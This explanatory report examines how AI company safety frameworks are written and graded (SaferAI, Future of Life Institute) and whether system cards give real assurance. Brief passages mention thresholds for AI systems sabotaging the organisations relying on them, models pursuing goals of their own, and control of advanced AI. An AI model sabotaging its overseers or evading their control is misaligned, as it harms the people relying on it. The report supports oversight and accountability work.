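# Grading AI company safety frameworks, and whether reported internal evaluations give assurance

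## What a safety framework promises and what assurance means

A safety framework is an AI company's published policy on how it will identify, test for and limit severe risks from its most capable models. Examples include Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. "Severe" here means risks of catastrophic harm, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon. Companies handle ordinary failures, such as false answers or offensive text, under other policies.

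Anthropic published the first safety framework in September 2023. Eleven other companies have since followed, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI. Lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union have drawn on the frameworks in writing rules for AI developers, and California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish one. Several outside groups turn the frameworks, and the test results that companies publish, into percentages and letter grades. Whether such a grade shows that a company tests its models properly depends on what the graders looked at and whether anyone outside the company checked it.

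### What a framework contains

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) group what a framework should contain into four categories: identifying risks, analysing them against a limit, reducing them, and governing the whole process. They work at SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates frameworks.

Safety frameworks tend to list only a few risks. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in effect since July, lists four: help with known kinds of chemical and biological weapons, help with novel ones, AI systems that might sabotage the organisations relying on them, and automated research in fields where sudden progress could upset international security.

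For each risk, the company sets a threshold, the level of capability or risk at which it needs stronger safeguards. The threshold is the "if" in an if-then rule. Anthropic's threshold for known weapons is a model that can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to make and use them. *Scaling AI Safely*, from the Federation of American Scientists, describes a simple rule of this kind in OpenAI's first framework, from December 2023. OpenAI scored its models on each risk and could release only those that scored "medium" or lower after safeguards. It could not further develop a model that scored above "high".

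The Federation objected that these scores depended on phrases like "meaningfully improved assistance", which reasonable people will interpret differently. Stelling and colleagues want both halves of the rule to be measurable. They would pair an indicator of risk, such as a test score, with an indicator of control, perhaps the share of attacks that a filter stops. They would also leave a safety margin and have the company commit to pausing if it cannot reach the required level of control.

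Anthropic now says it cannot give "highly specific advance detail" on which evaluations will decide whether a model has passed a threshold, and it centers its recommendations on a strong argument for safety instead. It also separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and it does not commit to following those recommendations if other developers don't. It reasons that if one developer paused alone, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. That may be right about the incentives, but this approach leaves outsiders with less to hold the company to.

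To find out whether a model has reached a threshold, a company runs dangerous capability evaluations, which are tests of whether the model can do something that could cause severe harm. In a test, the model might answer expert questions or try to break into a simulated computer network, or novices might attempt laboratory work with and without the model's help. A company's test of its own model is called an internal evaluation.

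A low score on such a test can mean either that the model lacks the ability or that the testers failed to bring it out. Elicitation is the testers' effort to get the best performance the model is capable of. They can let it reason in writing before it answers (chain-of-thought prompting), or give it many attempts and keep the best (best-of-N). These methods can change the score a lot. If a model has a 10% chance of solving a task on any single try, it has about a 65% chance of solving it at least once in ten independent tries (1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65). Two careful testers could therefore report 10% and 65% for the same model on the same task. In its first framework, OpenAI committed to fine-tuning models specially so that the tests would reflect the worst case it knew of.

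The "then" half of the rule consists of safeguards. Some protect the model from theft, and others limit what users can get out of it. For known weapons, Anthropic's plan includes automatic filters on dangerous exchanges, exemptions for vetted users, and bounties for people who find ways around the filters.

A safety framework also needs someone to make decisions under it. An earlier edition of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* provided for a Responsible Scaling Officer and set out steps from preliminary assessment through comprehensive assessment to a "capability decision". In the same edition, Anthropic promised to publish key materials on evaluation and deployment, with sensitive details removed. Companies usually publish such material in a system card, a report released with a model that includes its evaluation results. Some companies call it a model card, and California law uses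 the term "transparency report".

### One model from threshold to release

Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, went through this sequence. The threshold at issue was AI R&D-4, the lower of two levels into which Anthropic had split its thresholds for automating AI research in March 2025. A model crossed it if it could fully automate entry-level AI research work. For any model that did, the policy required Anthropic to write an affirmative case, a document identifying the most pressing risks from a model pursuing goals of its own and explaining how the company had reduced them.

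Anthropic determined that the model did not cross the threshold, but conceded in the system card that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder. Anthropic (2026) wrote in its log of policy updates that doing so took assessments "more subjective than we would like". Anthropic could therefore release the model without the affirmative case. It still published a report on the model's potential for sabotage, because at the launch of the previous model, Opus 4.5, it had promised one for every clearly more capable successor.

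Two weeks after that report, Anthropic replaced the whole policy. Under the current version, a model meets the research threshold if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if AI progress has dramatically accelerated for reasons that probably include automated research. This appears to be a higher bar than automating entry-level work, and Anthropic says it may be sensible to add earlier thresholds.

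Anthropic was fairly candid throughout, but it also set the threshold, chose the assessments, judged the outcome and wrote the public report. A reader of the system card can follow the reasoning but cannot confirm its premises from the card alone.

### What auditors mean by assurance

Accountants use "assurance" in a stricter sense than the everyday one. The IAASB, the board that writes international auditing standards, sets the international standard for assurance on most matters other than past financial accounts in *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013). That standard is still in use, except for sustainability reports, which now have their own, according to the IAASB's *ISSA 5000 Sustainability Assurance Fact Sheet* (2025).

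Assurance in this sense requires at least three parties. A responsible party answers for the matter under examination, a practitioner examines it, and intended users rely on the result. The practitioner must be independent and cannot be the responsible party, although the responsible party may hire the practitioner. It also requires an appropriate subject, suitable criteria, sufficient evidence and a written conclusion.

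In greenhouse gas reporting, for example, the subject is a firm's emissions and the criteria come from a measurement protocol. The firm applies the protocol to its emissions and produces a statement. The practitioner then gathers evidence and concludes whether the statement is free from material misstatement, a term the IAASB uses for both errors and omissions, deliberate or not. In a direct engagement, the practitioner also does the measuring.

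A system card is the equivalent of the emissions statement. The AI company is the responsible party, which does the measuring and presents the outcome, and regulators, customers and the public are the users. Without a practitioner, the card is an assertion of the kind that assurance would examine. It may well be true, since the company knows its model better than anyone and a false statement could damage its reputation or bring legal trouble. Those are reasons to give the card some weight, but they do not replace a check. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose graded levels of audit for AI companies. They write that public information rarely shows the precise conditions of an evaluation, whether its conclusions generalise, or whether the company softened or withheld unwelcome findings.

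Practitioners offer two levels of assurance. For *reasonable assurance*, they reduce the risk of a wrong conclusion to an acceptably low level and state the conclusion positively, as in "in our opinion" the company has complied, in all material respects, with the criteria. For *limited assurance*, they accept more risk and do less work. They may rely mainly on questions to staff and comparisons of figures, examine fewer items, and do little or no testing of the company's internal controls. They then state the conclusion negatively, saying that "nothing has come to our attention that causes us to believe" the statement is materially wrong. A limited assurance report ordinarily describes the work in more detail, because the assurance it gives depends on how thorough that work was.

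Even reasonable assurance is not certainty, because practitioners test selectively and most evidence is persuasive rather than conclusive. The IAASB adds that when a wrong conclusion would harm users severely enough, reasonable assurance may be the lowest level that is meaningful to them. Wrongly clearing a model of biological weapons risk seems to be such a case.

Some outside work on a company's claims is not assurance. In an *agreed-upon procedures* engagement, the practitioner carries out steps agreed in advance with the client and reports the factual findings without drawing a conclusion. An outside laboratory that runs tests the company chose and reports the scores is doing something closer to this than to assurance.

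The hardest assurance requirement to meet for AI is probably having suitable criteria. The IAASB requires criteria to be relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable. Criteria are reliable if different practitioners using them in similar circumstances would reach reasonably consistent results. Vague descriptions of expectations do not qualify. A threshold like "significantly help", with no evaluation named in advance, would probably not meet these requirements, and an auditor might have to decline to give a conclusion on whether a model had crossed it. The standard allows a practitioner to assess one aspect of a subject when suitable criteria exist only for that aspect, so an auditor might be able to vouch for part of a system card long before anyone could vouch for all of it.

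### Four claims inside one report

That makes it worth taking a system card apart. When a company publishes evaluation results and releases the model, it is in effect making four claims:

1. The company ran the tests.
2. It reported the results accurately and completely.
3. The tests could have found the danger.
4. The results justify the company's decision.

An invented company, Alder, illustrates the difference between what a framework promises and assurance. Its framework has two tests for biological risk. The first is a set of 100 questions about rescuing failed virus experiments. If the model scores 60 or more, Alder must install an effective filter on biology requests before release. In the second, specialists grade the laboratory plans that the model writes.

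Say Alder runs both tests on the model it intends to release. The system card includes the question score, 45, but leaves out the plans, which the specialists rated as good as their own. Every number on the card is correct, but the omission makes the report misleading.

Now suppose Alder publishes everything, the score is still 45, and the specialists' verdict is mild. But Alder's staff asked each question only once, used a version of the model trained to refuse dangerous requests, and marked every refusal as a wrong answer. If someone got past the refusals, the model would score 75. The report is accurate and complete, but the test could not have found the danger.

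Suppose, finally, that Alder removes the refusals for testing, allows several attempts, gets 75 and publishes it. It installs a filter, as its framework requires, and releases the model. Nobody has tried to break the filter. The testing was good and the reporting honest, but the results do not justify the release, because Alder has not shown that the filter contains the danger found in testing.

The release might still do no harm. A company can be lucky, and a harmless outcome would not turn Alder's evidence into a justification.

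Different evidence bears on each claim. Records can show whether Alder ran the tests, including dated logs, the exact model version, and the computing time used. An auditor with access to these records could settle the question much as auditors settle whether a factory carried out its safety inspections. The version matters because a company that tests an early version and ships a later one has not tested the model it ships.

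To check accuracy, someone needs the raw outputs so they can recompute the scores. Completeness is harder to check, because a reader can compare the published numbers with one another but can't tell from the document whether a test was left out. The best remedy is to fix the list of planned tests before the results come in.

Whether the tests could have found the danger is a scientific question that honest record-keeping alone can't answer. The relevant evidence includes how many attempts the testers made, what tools and prompts they used, how they treated refusals, and whether other testers could get the same model to perform better. Testers can also run the test on a model known to have the ability and see whether the test detects it.

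The decision needs the widest range of evidence: the reasoning that links a score to real-world harm, attacks on the safeguards, and the record of who made the decision and what objections they overruled. It also involves forecasting what users and attackers will do, and IAASB notes that evidence about the future is likely to be less objective than evidence about the past.

### Promise, conduct and disclosure

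A grade for a company's safety work can measure what the company promises, what it does, or what it discloses. SaferAI's ratings measure promises. Stelling and colleagues scored the text of frameworks, and they acknowledge the limitation that documented commitments may not reflect actual practice. The AI Safety Index of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit organisation, also covers a company's wider practices. On other indicators, a company scores higher for publishing a system card, or for including more detail in it.

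Anthropic's first year under its framework shows how far the three can diverge. The company had promised to evaluate its models every three months. In October 2024 it reported that it had finished its latest round three days late and that some evaluations had lacked basic elicitation techniques, including best-of-N and chain-of-thought prompting. The judgement that these lapses posed minimal risk was again Anthropic's own. The company lengthened the interval between evaluations to six months to avoid rushed work.

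Someone grading promises would have given Anthropic credit for the three-month testing interval and might have taken some away when the interval doubled, even if the less frequent tests were better. Someone grading conduct would mark the company down for weak elicitation. On disclosure, Anthropic earns credit for reporting its lapses, but a company that had the same lapses and didn't report them would look better on conduct to anyone who had only public documents.

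Brundage and colleagues observe that most outside assessments of AI companies rely on public information and publicly accessible products. A grade for promises therefore does not show whether the company ran a particular test on a particular model. A grade for disclosure shows that the company has made claims specific enough to check. Only a grade for conduct bears directly on whether those claims are true, and if the evidence comes from the company's own publications, the grade has the same gaps as those publications.

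## Grading a written safety framework

A company's promises are easier to grade than its conduct, because anyone can read its published safety framework. Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) proposed grading these frameworks from A to F in *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks*, when only four companies had published one. They hoped that public grades would push companies to compete on safety and give regulators practice at a task the law might one day require of them. They graded only invented frameworks, to illustrate the method. SaferAI later graded twelve real ones with a different method.

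### Seven criteria and six letters

Alaga and colleagues ask whether a framework would keep risks to an acceptable level if the company followed it, whether the company will follow it, and whether third parties can provide assurance on both points. They divide these three questions into seven criteria, each with two to four indicators, for a total of 21. The indicators are the specific things a grader should look for.

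| Category | Criterion | Indicators |
|---|---|---|
| Effectiveness | Credibility | Causal pathways from the measures to lower risk; empirical evidence; expert opinion |
| Effectiveness | Robustness | Safety margins; redundancies; stress testing; revisions |
| Adherence | Feasibility | Difficulty; in-house competence; resources |
| Adherence | Compliance | Ownership; incentives; monitoring; oversight |
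| Adherence | Empowerment | Access to resources; autonomy |
| Assurance | Transparency | Clarity; comprehensiveness; rationales |
| Assurance | External scrutiny | Expert review; implementation audits |

Graders give each criterion a letter grade based on how fully the framework satisfies it, how much room for improvement remains, and whether the company's effort matches the stakes. On external scrutiny, for example, an A means that the framework fully satisfies the criterion, any further improvement would be marginal, and the effort is clearly in proportion to the danger. A company might earn an A by having independent experts review each version of its framework and auditors check every year that staff follow it. An F means that the framework fails the criterion completely, almost every part needs work, and the effort is "far from commensurate with the stakes". A framework that doesn't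 mention outside reviewers would probably get an F.

The middle letters are harder to tell apart. A framework gets a D if it "partially" satisfies a criterion and an E if it does so "minimally", and Alaga and colleagues concede that graders may struggle with the difference. The grades also mix quality with effort, so it isn't obvious what transparency grade a company should get if it writes very clear commitments in an afternoon.

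Credibility is probably the most demanding of the seven criteria, because Alaga and colleagues do not tie it to current best practice. A company could adopt every measure experts now recommend and still get a low grade if nobody had good evidence that the measures work. Alaga and colleagues even allow that the ideal framework might forbid training the most capable models until someone can formally verify that they are safe.

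They suggest three ways to apply the rubric. In a survey, independent experts grade each criterion and the organisers average the results. More than 20 respondents would be preferable, but few people have the expertise and the questionnaire takes time. In a Delphi study, the experts fill in the same survey, see the group's combined answers and anonymous reasons, discuss them in a workshop and then revise their grades. The discussion exposes each grader to new arguments, though some may shift their grades towards those of the most prominent expert. In an audit, the graders also see confidential documents and interview staff, which costs more and requires the company's cooperation.

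The choice of method matters because a framework's text shows only some of what the rubric covers. A survey respondent can judge clarity by reading the framework, but mostly has to guess whether the safety staff have enough money and independence, which an auditor could ask them about.

Alaga and colleagues advise against a single overall grade, because their criteria have no weights and are unlikely to matter equally. Suppose a framework got an F on credibility and robustness and an A on the other five criteria. If an A counts as 5 and an F as 0, the average is 25/7, or about 3.6, which rounds to 4, a B. The company would get that B for a clear, well-staffed and regularly audited plan, even though nobody had reason to think the plan would work.

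As an alternative, they suggest multiplying the scores for effectiveness, adherence and assurance, so that a company could not make up for a zero on one with high marks on the others. They also weight each factor, but the weights don't change the ranking, because (w₁E)(w₂A)(w₃S) equals w₁w₂w₃ × EAS, and w₁w₂w₃ is the same for every framework. To make effectiveness count for more, a grader would have to raise its score to a power greater than one.

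### How SaferAI turns a text into a percentage

Stelling and colleagues do give each company a single number. They score each company on 65 criteria, most of them about as narrow as one of Alaga and colleagues' indicators, and combine the scores in a weighted average. The criteria fall into the four categories described earlier (identifying, analysing and reducing risks, and governing the process), each worth a quarter of the total.

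The criteria come from a risk management scheme that three of the same researchers had helped write and that borrows from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Stelling and colleagues call it an aspirational benchmark. They expect low scores from an industry with only a few years of practice, so a score of 50% on their scale is not a narrow pass.

SaferAI grades only the frameworks. Its first ratings, in 2024, also counted system cards and research papers, but the group dropped these for three reasons. A system card may describe something a company did once, while a framework is a standing commitment. Large companies publish more and would gain from the extra material. System cards also vary in detail, even within one company, which makes them hard to grade consistently. Dropping the extra material made the comparison fairer, but a company gets no credit for excellent tests that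 it describes only in a system card.

A researcher grades a company on each criterion by comparing its framework with a short checklist. One criterion is whether the company has defined, at least in words, the most risk it will accept. The checklist requires a limit for each kind of risk, stated as either a scenario or a number. Meta described the catastrophic outcomes it must prevent, such as widespread economic damage from large-scale fraud, and got 75%. xAI gave figures (more than one hundred deaths or over $1 billion in damage) but only for misuse of its models, not for loss of control over them, and got 50%. Google DeepMind referred to a "heightened risk of severe harm" without defining the phrase, and got 10%.

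There are seven possible scores. A company gets 0% if it doesn't mention the matter, 10% if it barely acknowledges it, and 25% if its text is sparse. Decent text with important gaps gets 50%, and substantial detail with only minor gaps gets 75%. Comprehensive treatment gets 90%, and exemplary treatment gets 100%. The steps are smaller at the ends because the researchers wanted to separate a company that says nothing from one that says a little.

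The wording of this scale is a little misleading, because a reader could easily think it grades what a company does rather than what its framework says. For 100%, Stelling and colleagues write that "implementation is exemplary", although they looked only at documents and could not see what companies had implemented. Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025), a news report on the ratings SaferAI released in July 2025, likewise said that 100% meant companies had implemented measures in an exemplary fashion.

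Firm wording such as "we will" scores higher than hedged wording such as "we may consider", because outsiders can hold a company to it. The rule is reasonable but imprecise in practice. OpenAI and xAI both got 50% on the criterion about pausing development when safeguards fall short. OpenAI promised to "halt further development" at its highest danger level but did not cover withdrawing a model already in use. xAI wrote only that it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" if the risks were "material and unjustifiable". A reader who sees only the score cannot tell which company made the firmer promise.

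Stelling and colleagues set the weights by their own judgement of what matters. For some criteria they take the higher of two scores, so a company can meet the same goal in different ways. For instance, strong checks by outsiders can stand in for a detailed description of the company's own safeguards.

One researcher scored the first three categories and another scored governance. Two more then reviewed all 780 scores (65 criteria for each of twelve companies) for consistency and sound reasoning. The reviewers worked from existing scores, which is a weaker check than having two people grade the same text blind. But the group published the quotations and reasoning behind every score, more than 100,000 words in total, so anyone who thinks a company deserved 50% rather than 25% can read why it got the lower score.

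### The scores

| Company | Overall | Governance | Reducing risks | Identifying risks | Analysing risks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 49% | 41% | 26% | 21% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 35% | 38% | 32% | 28% |
| G42 | 24% | 38% | 24% | 17% | 18% |
| Meta | 21% | 15% | 20% | 23% | 27% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 12% | 27% | 22% | 21% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 25% | 28% | 7% | 13% |
| Amazon | 18% | 21% | 23% | 11% | 16% |
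| xAI | 16% | 16% | 5% | 22% | 21% |
| NVIDIA | 16% | 23% | 14% | 14% | 11% |
| Magic | 11% | 10% | 8% | 12% | 14% |
| Naver | 10% | 18% | 8% | 7% | 7% |
| Cohere | 8% | 7% | 12% | 7% | 5% |
| Median | 18% | 20% | 21% | 16% | 17% |
| Best practice among peers | 54% | 75% | 54% | 47% | 39% |

SaferAI helped write the framework of the third-placed company, G42 of Abu Dhabi, as Stelling and colleagues disclose. A company that gets drafting help from its future graders should find it easier to write what they are looking for, though this doesn't show that G42's score is wrong.

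Companies scored lowest on criteria that call for numbers or for plans against unfamiliar dangers. None of the twelve expressed the risk it would accept as a probability multiplied by a severity. None scored above 10% on looking for kinds of risk it had not already listed. The median score for measures against loss of control was 6%.

The 54% in the bottom row is a hypothetical score that Stelling and colleagues call the "peer ceiling". They took the highest score any company achieved on each criterion and combined these scores with the usual weights. For example, half of the oversight score is for a board committee that oversees risk decisions, and half is for an oversight body outside the board. OpenAI and Naver scored highest on the first half, with 90%. Anthropic scored highest on the second, with 75%, because of its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body separate from its board of directors.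 The ceiling for oversight is therefore (90 + 75)/2, or about 83%. Anthropic had the highest actual oversight score, but it was only 50% because Anthropic scored 25% on the board committee.

The same calculation across all the criteria gives 75%, 54%, 47% and 39% for the four categories, an average of 54%. This is three times the median, so Stelling and colleagues conclude that much stronger frameworks are feasible and that low scores may reflect what companies chose to adopt. Their strongest example is governance, because banks and nuclear operators have long had risk committees and internal auditors that AI companies could copy. The ceiling for risk analysis is only 39%, perhaps because the methods do not exist yet.

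The 54% figure may overstate what one company could do. On 16 of the 65 criteria, the best score came from outside the five companies that Stelling and colleagues regard as leading in model capabilities. They acknowledge that a company with less capable models may find ambitious promises easier to make, since it faces less pressure to carry them out. Generous grading can also inflate the figure. Suppose all twelve companies deserve 50% on a criterion, and the graders have a one in ten chance of overrating each, independently. The chance that they overrate at least one, and so raise the best score, is 1 − 0.9¹² ≈ 0.72. The reviewers' comparisons across companies should catch some of these errors, so the real effect is probably smaller.

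SaferAI's 34% score for Anthropic is for version 2.2 of the company's policy, which the policy's changelog dates to May 2025. Anthropic replaced it on 24 February 2026 with a version GovAI describes as substantially updated. Some of the other scores may also be out of date, because Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have all published or updated fuller frameworks, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026).

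### What a promise to share results can earn

SaferAI publishes its grading weights, so readers can work out how much of a grade depends on any one promise. A useful example is "Transparency of evaluation results," on which OpenAI and Microsoft both scored 64%.

SaferAI gives 85% of this item's weight to sharing results with the right people and 15% to a commitment not to interfere with what outside evaluators write. Both companies got 75% on sharing and zero on non-interference, so each scored 0.85 × 75% + 0.15 × 0% = 63.75% on the item.

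OpenAI got its 75% for promising to publish information about its results for major deployments and letting employees request summaries. It lost marks because it did not promise to alert anyone if a model reached its highest danger level. Microsoft promised to publish information on each model's capabilities and limitations, and seemed to share considerable detail about its safeguards with the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body.

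The item sits three levels down in the scoring, and its weight shrinks at each level:

| Level | Weight within the level above | Share of the overall score |
|---|---|---|
| Reducing risks | 25% | 25% |
| Continuous monitoring | 50% | 12.5% |
| Transparency of evaluation results | 10% | 1.25% |
| Sharing results | 85% | 1.06% |
| Non-interference | 15% | 0.19% |

A score of 63.75% on an item worth 1.25% of the total adds about 0.8 percentage points to OpenAI's total of 33 or Microsoft's 18. OpenAI's promise to publish also earned it about 0.3 points under governance, where it scored 75% on a criterion about reporting risks to the public that is worth about 0.4% of the total. Altogether, the promise to share results brought OpenAI roughly 1.1 points, so a company could refuse to publish anything about its tests and lose very little of its score.

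All twelve companies scored zero on non-interference. Each could have gained at most 0.19 points by promising to let outside evaluators write their reports freely. That seems a small reward for something that would make published results much easier to believe.

The criteria on how a company tests for dangerous capabilities make up 5% of the total. The elicitation criterion, which bears most directly on whether the tests could find a danger, is worth 1.5%. OpenAI scored highest on it, with 90%, for the range of methods it outlined. The criterion on how often a company tests is worth 1.25%. Anthropic got full marks on it for tying its tests both to a fixed interval and to increases in computing power. Anthropic had earlier lengthened that interval to six months, but this did not lower its score because SaferAI's checklist gives six months as an example of a suitable interval.

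Because the score averages so many criteria, a company can also withdraw a promise that many people would consider central and hardly change its grade. The criterion on pausing development is worth 3.25%, so Anthropic's 50% on it added 1.6 points to its overall score. In its 2026 rewrite, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally, and the Future of Life Institute has urged it to reverse this. If a grader gave the new version zero for pausing and left every other score alone, Anthropic would fall from 34% to about 33%. The rewrite changed much else, so this is not a forecast of its next grade. The multiplication that Alaga and colleagues suggested would penalise a very weak category more, but it would not fix this problem by itself, because a single promise can also have little effect on its category's score.

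### Presence and quality

Stelling and colleagues acknowledge a larger limit of their method. They can score whether a framework describes a process, but not whether the process is any good. A company could earn marks for defining a danger threshold set too high to catch anything before release. It could also earn marks for promising outside audits, then hire auditors who lack expertise or independence.

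Alder, the invented company from the previous section, would do well on some of these criteria. It has a numerical threshold of 60 correct answers out of 100, tied to a specific safeguard. No real company scored above 25% for quantitative thresholds, so Alder might well have scored highest. But its score would be the same whether its staff tested the model properly or asked each question once and counted refusals as wrong answers.

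The graders mainly check whether a framework includes the relevant content, but they also reward detail and justification. Amazon got the highest score for measures against theft of its models, 74%, after describing them over nearly three pages and naming specific encryption standards. Such detail is some evidence of quality, because a company with no security programme would struggle to invent it convincingly. It is weaker evidence when it describes a promise about the future, which takes little effort to write down.

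Because of the other gap, between what companies write and what they do, a company with careful internal practices and a thin framework will score too low, and one that breaks its promises will score too high. As an example of a broken promise, Stelling and colleagues cite xAI's release of its model Grok 4 without a model card, despite the company's commitment to share evaluation results.

They reply that a framework should give outsiders something to hold the company to. They chose practices that they believe companies ought to document in public. A company may object that detailed promises expose it to legal liability, but they see that exposure as part of the accountability a framework should provide. They conclude that a low score means the framework, taken at face value, probably describes inadequate risk management.

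Grading only the written text is a good answer to a company that says it does more than it writes, because outsiders cannot rely on work they cannot see, and the company can abandon that work without anyone noticing. It is less persuasive as a way to judge safety, since a company that writes "may" but always acts scores lower than a less safe company that writes "will" and does not act. Some companies treat their frameworks as working documents for an immature field, and Stelling and colleagues accept that flexible wording may suit that purpose.

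The reply also doesn't address the problem of quality, since a company can make a firm, detailed and public promise to run a bad test. A low SaferAI score is therefore more informative than a high one, because it shows that outsiders have little to hold the company to, whatever it does internally. A high score would show that they have plenty, but a grader would need internal documents and performance data to find out whether the company's tests and safeguards work.

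## Grading a company's overall safety practice

SaferAI grades only what companies write in their frameworks, while the Future of Life Institute also tries to grade what they do. Its AI Safety Index, published twice a year, gives each company a letter grade for its overall safety practice. The latest edition, from July 2026, assesses nine companies on subjects as different as biological weapons tests, military contracts and whistleblowing. Most of the evidence comes from the companies, so the grades for testing depend heavily on what each company chose to report.

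### From evidence to grade

The institute chose companies mainly by their models' April 2026 rankings on Arena, a public leaderboard, and included at least one company each from North America, Europe and Asia. Its researchers then collected evidence on 37 indicators in six domains, stopping on 3 June.

| Domain | Indicators | Subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Risk Assessment | 6 | Dangerous capability evaluations, elicitation, trials with people, outside review and testing, bug bounties |
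| Current Harms | 9 | Safety benchmarks, protection against tampering, watermarks, privacy, incidents, military use |
| Safety Frameworks | 4 | Identifying, analysing and reducing risks, and governing the process |
| Existential Safety | 4 | Plans for controlling very advanced AI, monitoring of models used inside the company, safety research, support for outside researchers |
| Governance and Accountability | 4 | Legal structure (one indicator) and whistleblowing (three) |
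| Information Sharing | 10 | Published instructions to models, voluntary agreements, incident reporting, public policy |

The researchers draw on system cards, research papers, company policies, interviews with executives, news reports and benchmark results from outside groups. For Safety Frameworks, they use SaferAI's criteria and evidence, but their own reviewers assign the scores. They also send each company a survey of 35 questions, 16 of them on whistleblowing. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai answered the latest survey.

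Answering questions candidly can hurt a company's assessment. OpenAI disclosed that outsiders finished testing GPT-5.5 after OpenAI's staff were using the model widely. The institute now recommends that OpenAI assess the risks of internal use before that use begins. Anthropic and Google DeepMind did not say when their outside tests took place, and neither received that recommendation.

Seven reviewers grade the companies on the evidence. They include Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, Yi Zeng, an AI researcher at Renmin University of China, and Sneha Revanur, who founded the youth advocacy group Encode. The institute gives them a grading sheet for each domain, which lists the evidence on every company by indicator. It also summarises the relevant Chinese regulations, American state laws and European code of practice as background, not as grading criteria.

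Each reviewer grades only the domains they know well and gives every company one letter per domain. The institute sets no weights for the indicators within a domain, so one reviewer might care most about elicitation and another about outside testing. It averages the reviewers' grades to get a domain score, then averages the six domain scores:

overall score = (D₁ + D₂ + D₃ + D₄ + D₅ + D₆) / 6

where each D is the mean of the grades from the reviewers who covered that domain. A reviewer therefore has more influence in a domain that few others cover. With three reviewers in a domain, each controls a third of a sixth, or about 5.6%, of the overall score. With all seven, each controls about 2.4%.

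The institute says it chose reviewers with relevant expertise and no conflicts of interest. It keeps their individual grades confidential, which may help them be frank but also hides how much they disagreed. Axios pointed out, in *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, that several reviewers share significant concerns about advanced AI, and that the institute has long campaigned for strong action against catastrophic risks. This probably matters most in Existential Safety, where reviewers have to judge whether a plan for controlling future systems is credible. It matters less for questions such as whether a company has a bug bounty.

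### The Summer 2026 grades

| Company | Overall | Score | Risk Assessment | Current Harms | Safety Frameworks | Existential Safety | Governance | Information Sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
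| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D- | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F | D- | F | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F | F | F | F | F | D- |

The institute converts between letters and numbers as American universities do, with an A worth 4.0, a B 3.0, a C 2.0, a D 1.0 and an F zero. A plus or minus moves the grade by about 0.3. Each number seems to be the minimum score for its grade, since Anthropic got a C+ with 2.66, which is much closer to a B- (2.7) than to a C+ (2.3). OpenAI's 2.28 is just short of a C+, and the institute lists it as a C in its tables but a C+ in one passage of the text. The previous edition, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), gave OpenAI 2.31 and a C+, so a drop of 0.03 lowered its grade to a C in the tables. xAI got an F and needed another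 0.05 for a higher grade.

Because the institute rounds letter grades down, readers can't reproduce the overall scores from them. Anthropic's six domain letters average 2.55, but its overall score is 2.66. Mistral's five Fs and a D- average only 0.12, but its overall score is 0.33, so at least one reviewer must have graded it above an F in a domain where its letter grade is F.

The overall grade also covers much more than testing for severe risks. Reviewers failed xAI on Current Harms over reports that its Grok model had produced sexual images of children. They marked Meta down in the same domain partly for a $375 million jury finding about children's safety. These are good reasons to think badly of a company's safety practice, but they are little evidence of whether it would notice that a model could help make a biological weapon. The Risk Assessment grade is the most relevant to that question.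 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all got a C+ for it, although OpenAI had the highest underlying score.

### What reviewers see on testing

The institute says that Risk Assessment concerns "implemented assessments, not stated commitments". It supplies a scale to keep reviewers consistent:

| Grade | Quality of assessment | Outside involvement | Serious harms |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Comprehensive and state of the art, with strong validity and reproducibility | Independent review | No potential for serious harm |
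| B | Robust, with good validity and elicitation | Limited external review | Well controlled |
| C | Partial, with uneven validity or elicitation | Little | Mostly controlled |
| D | Fragmented, with weak validity and elicitation | None | Poorly controlled |
| F | No credible assessment | None specified | Uncontrolled |

The last column is awkward in a grade for assessment. Suppose a company tests its model very well and discovers that the model could help someone start an epidemic. The testing deserves an A, but the model has the potential for serious harm. Sensible reviewers could disagree about which part of the grade's description counts.

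Reviewers apply the scale to six indicators. A company earns credit on some of them mainly for what it does, but on elicitation for explaining what it did.

| Indicator | What earns credit | Doing or describing | What the institute found for the nine flagship models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capability evaluations | Testing for severe risks before release | Doing, as shown in system cards | Five companies reported such tests |
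| Elicitation | Explaining how testers brought out the model's full abilities | Describing | The same five explained at least one technique |
| Human uplift trials | Running controlled experiments on whether the model helps people cause harm, and publishing the methods | Mostly doing | None |
| Independent review of safety evaluations | Having outside experts check the company's own evaluations | Doing | None |
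| External testing before release | Giving outsiders access to the model and freedom in how they test and publish | Doing | Four companies |
| Bug bounties | Paying outsiders to find unsafe behaviour | Doing | Five companies have programmes, of varying relevance |

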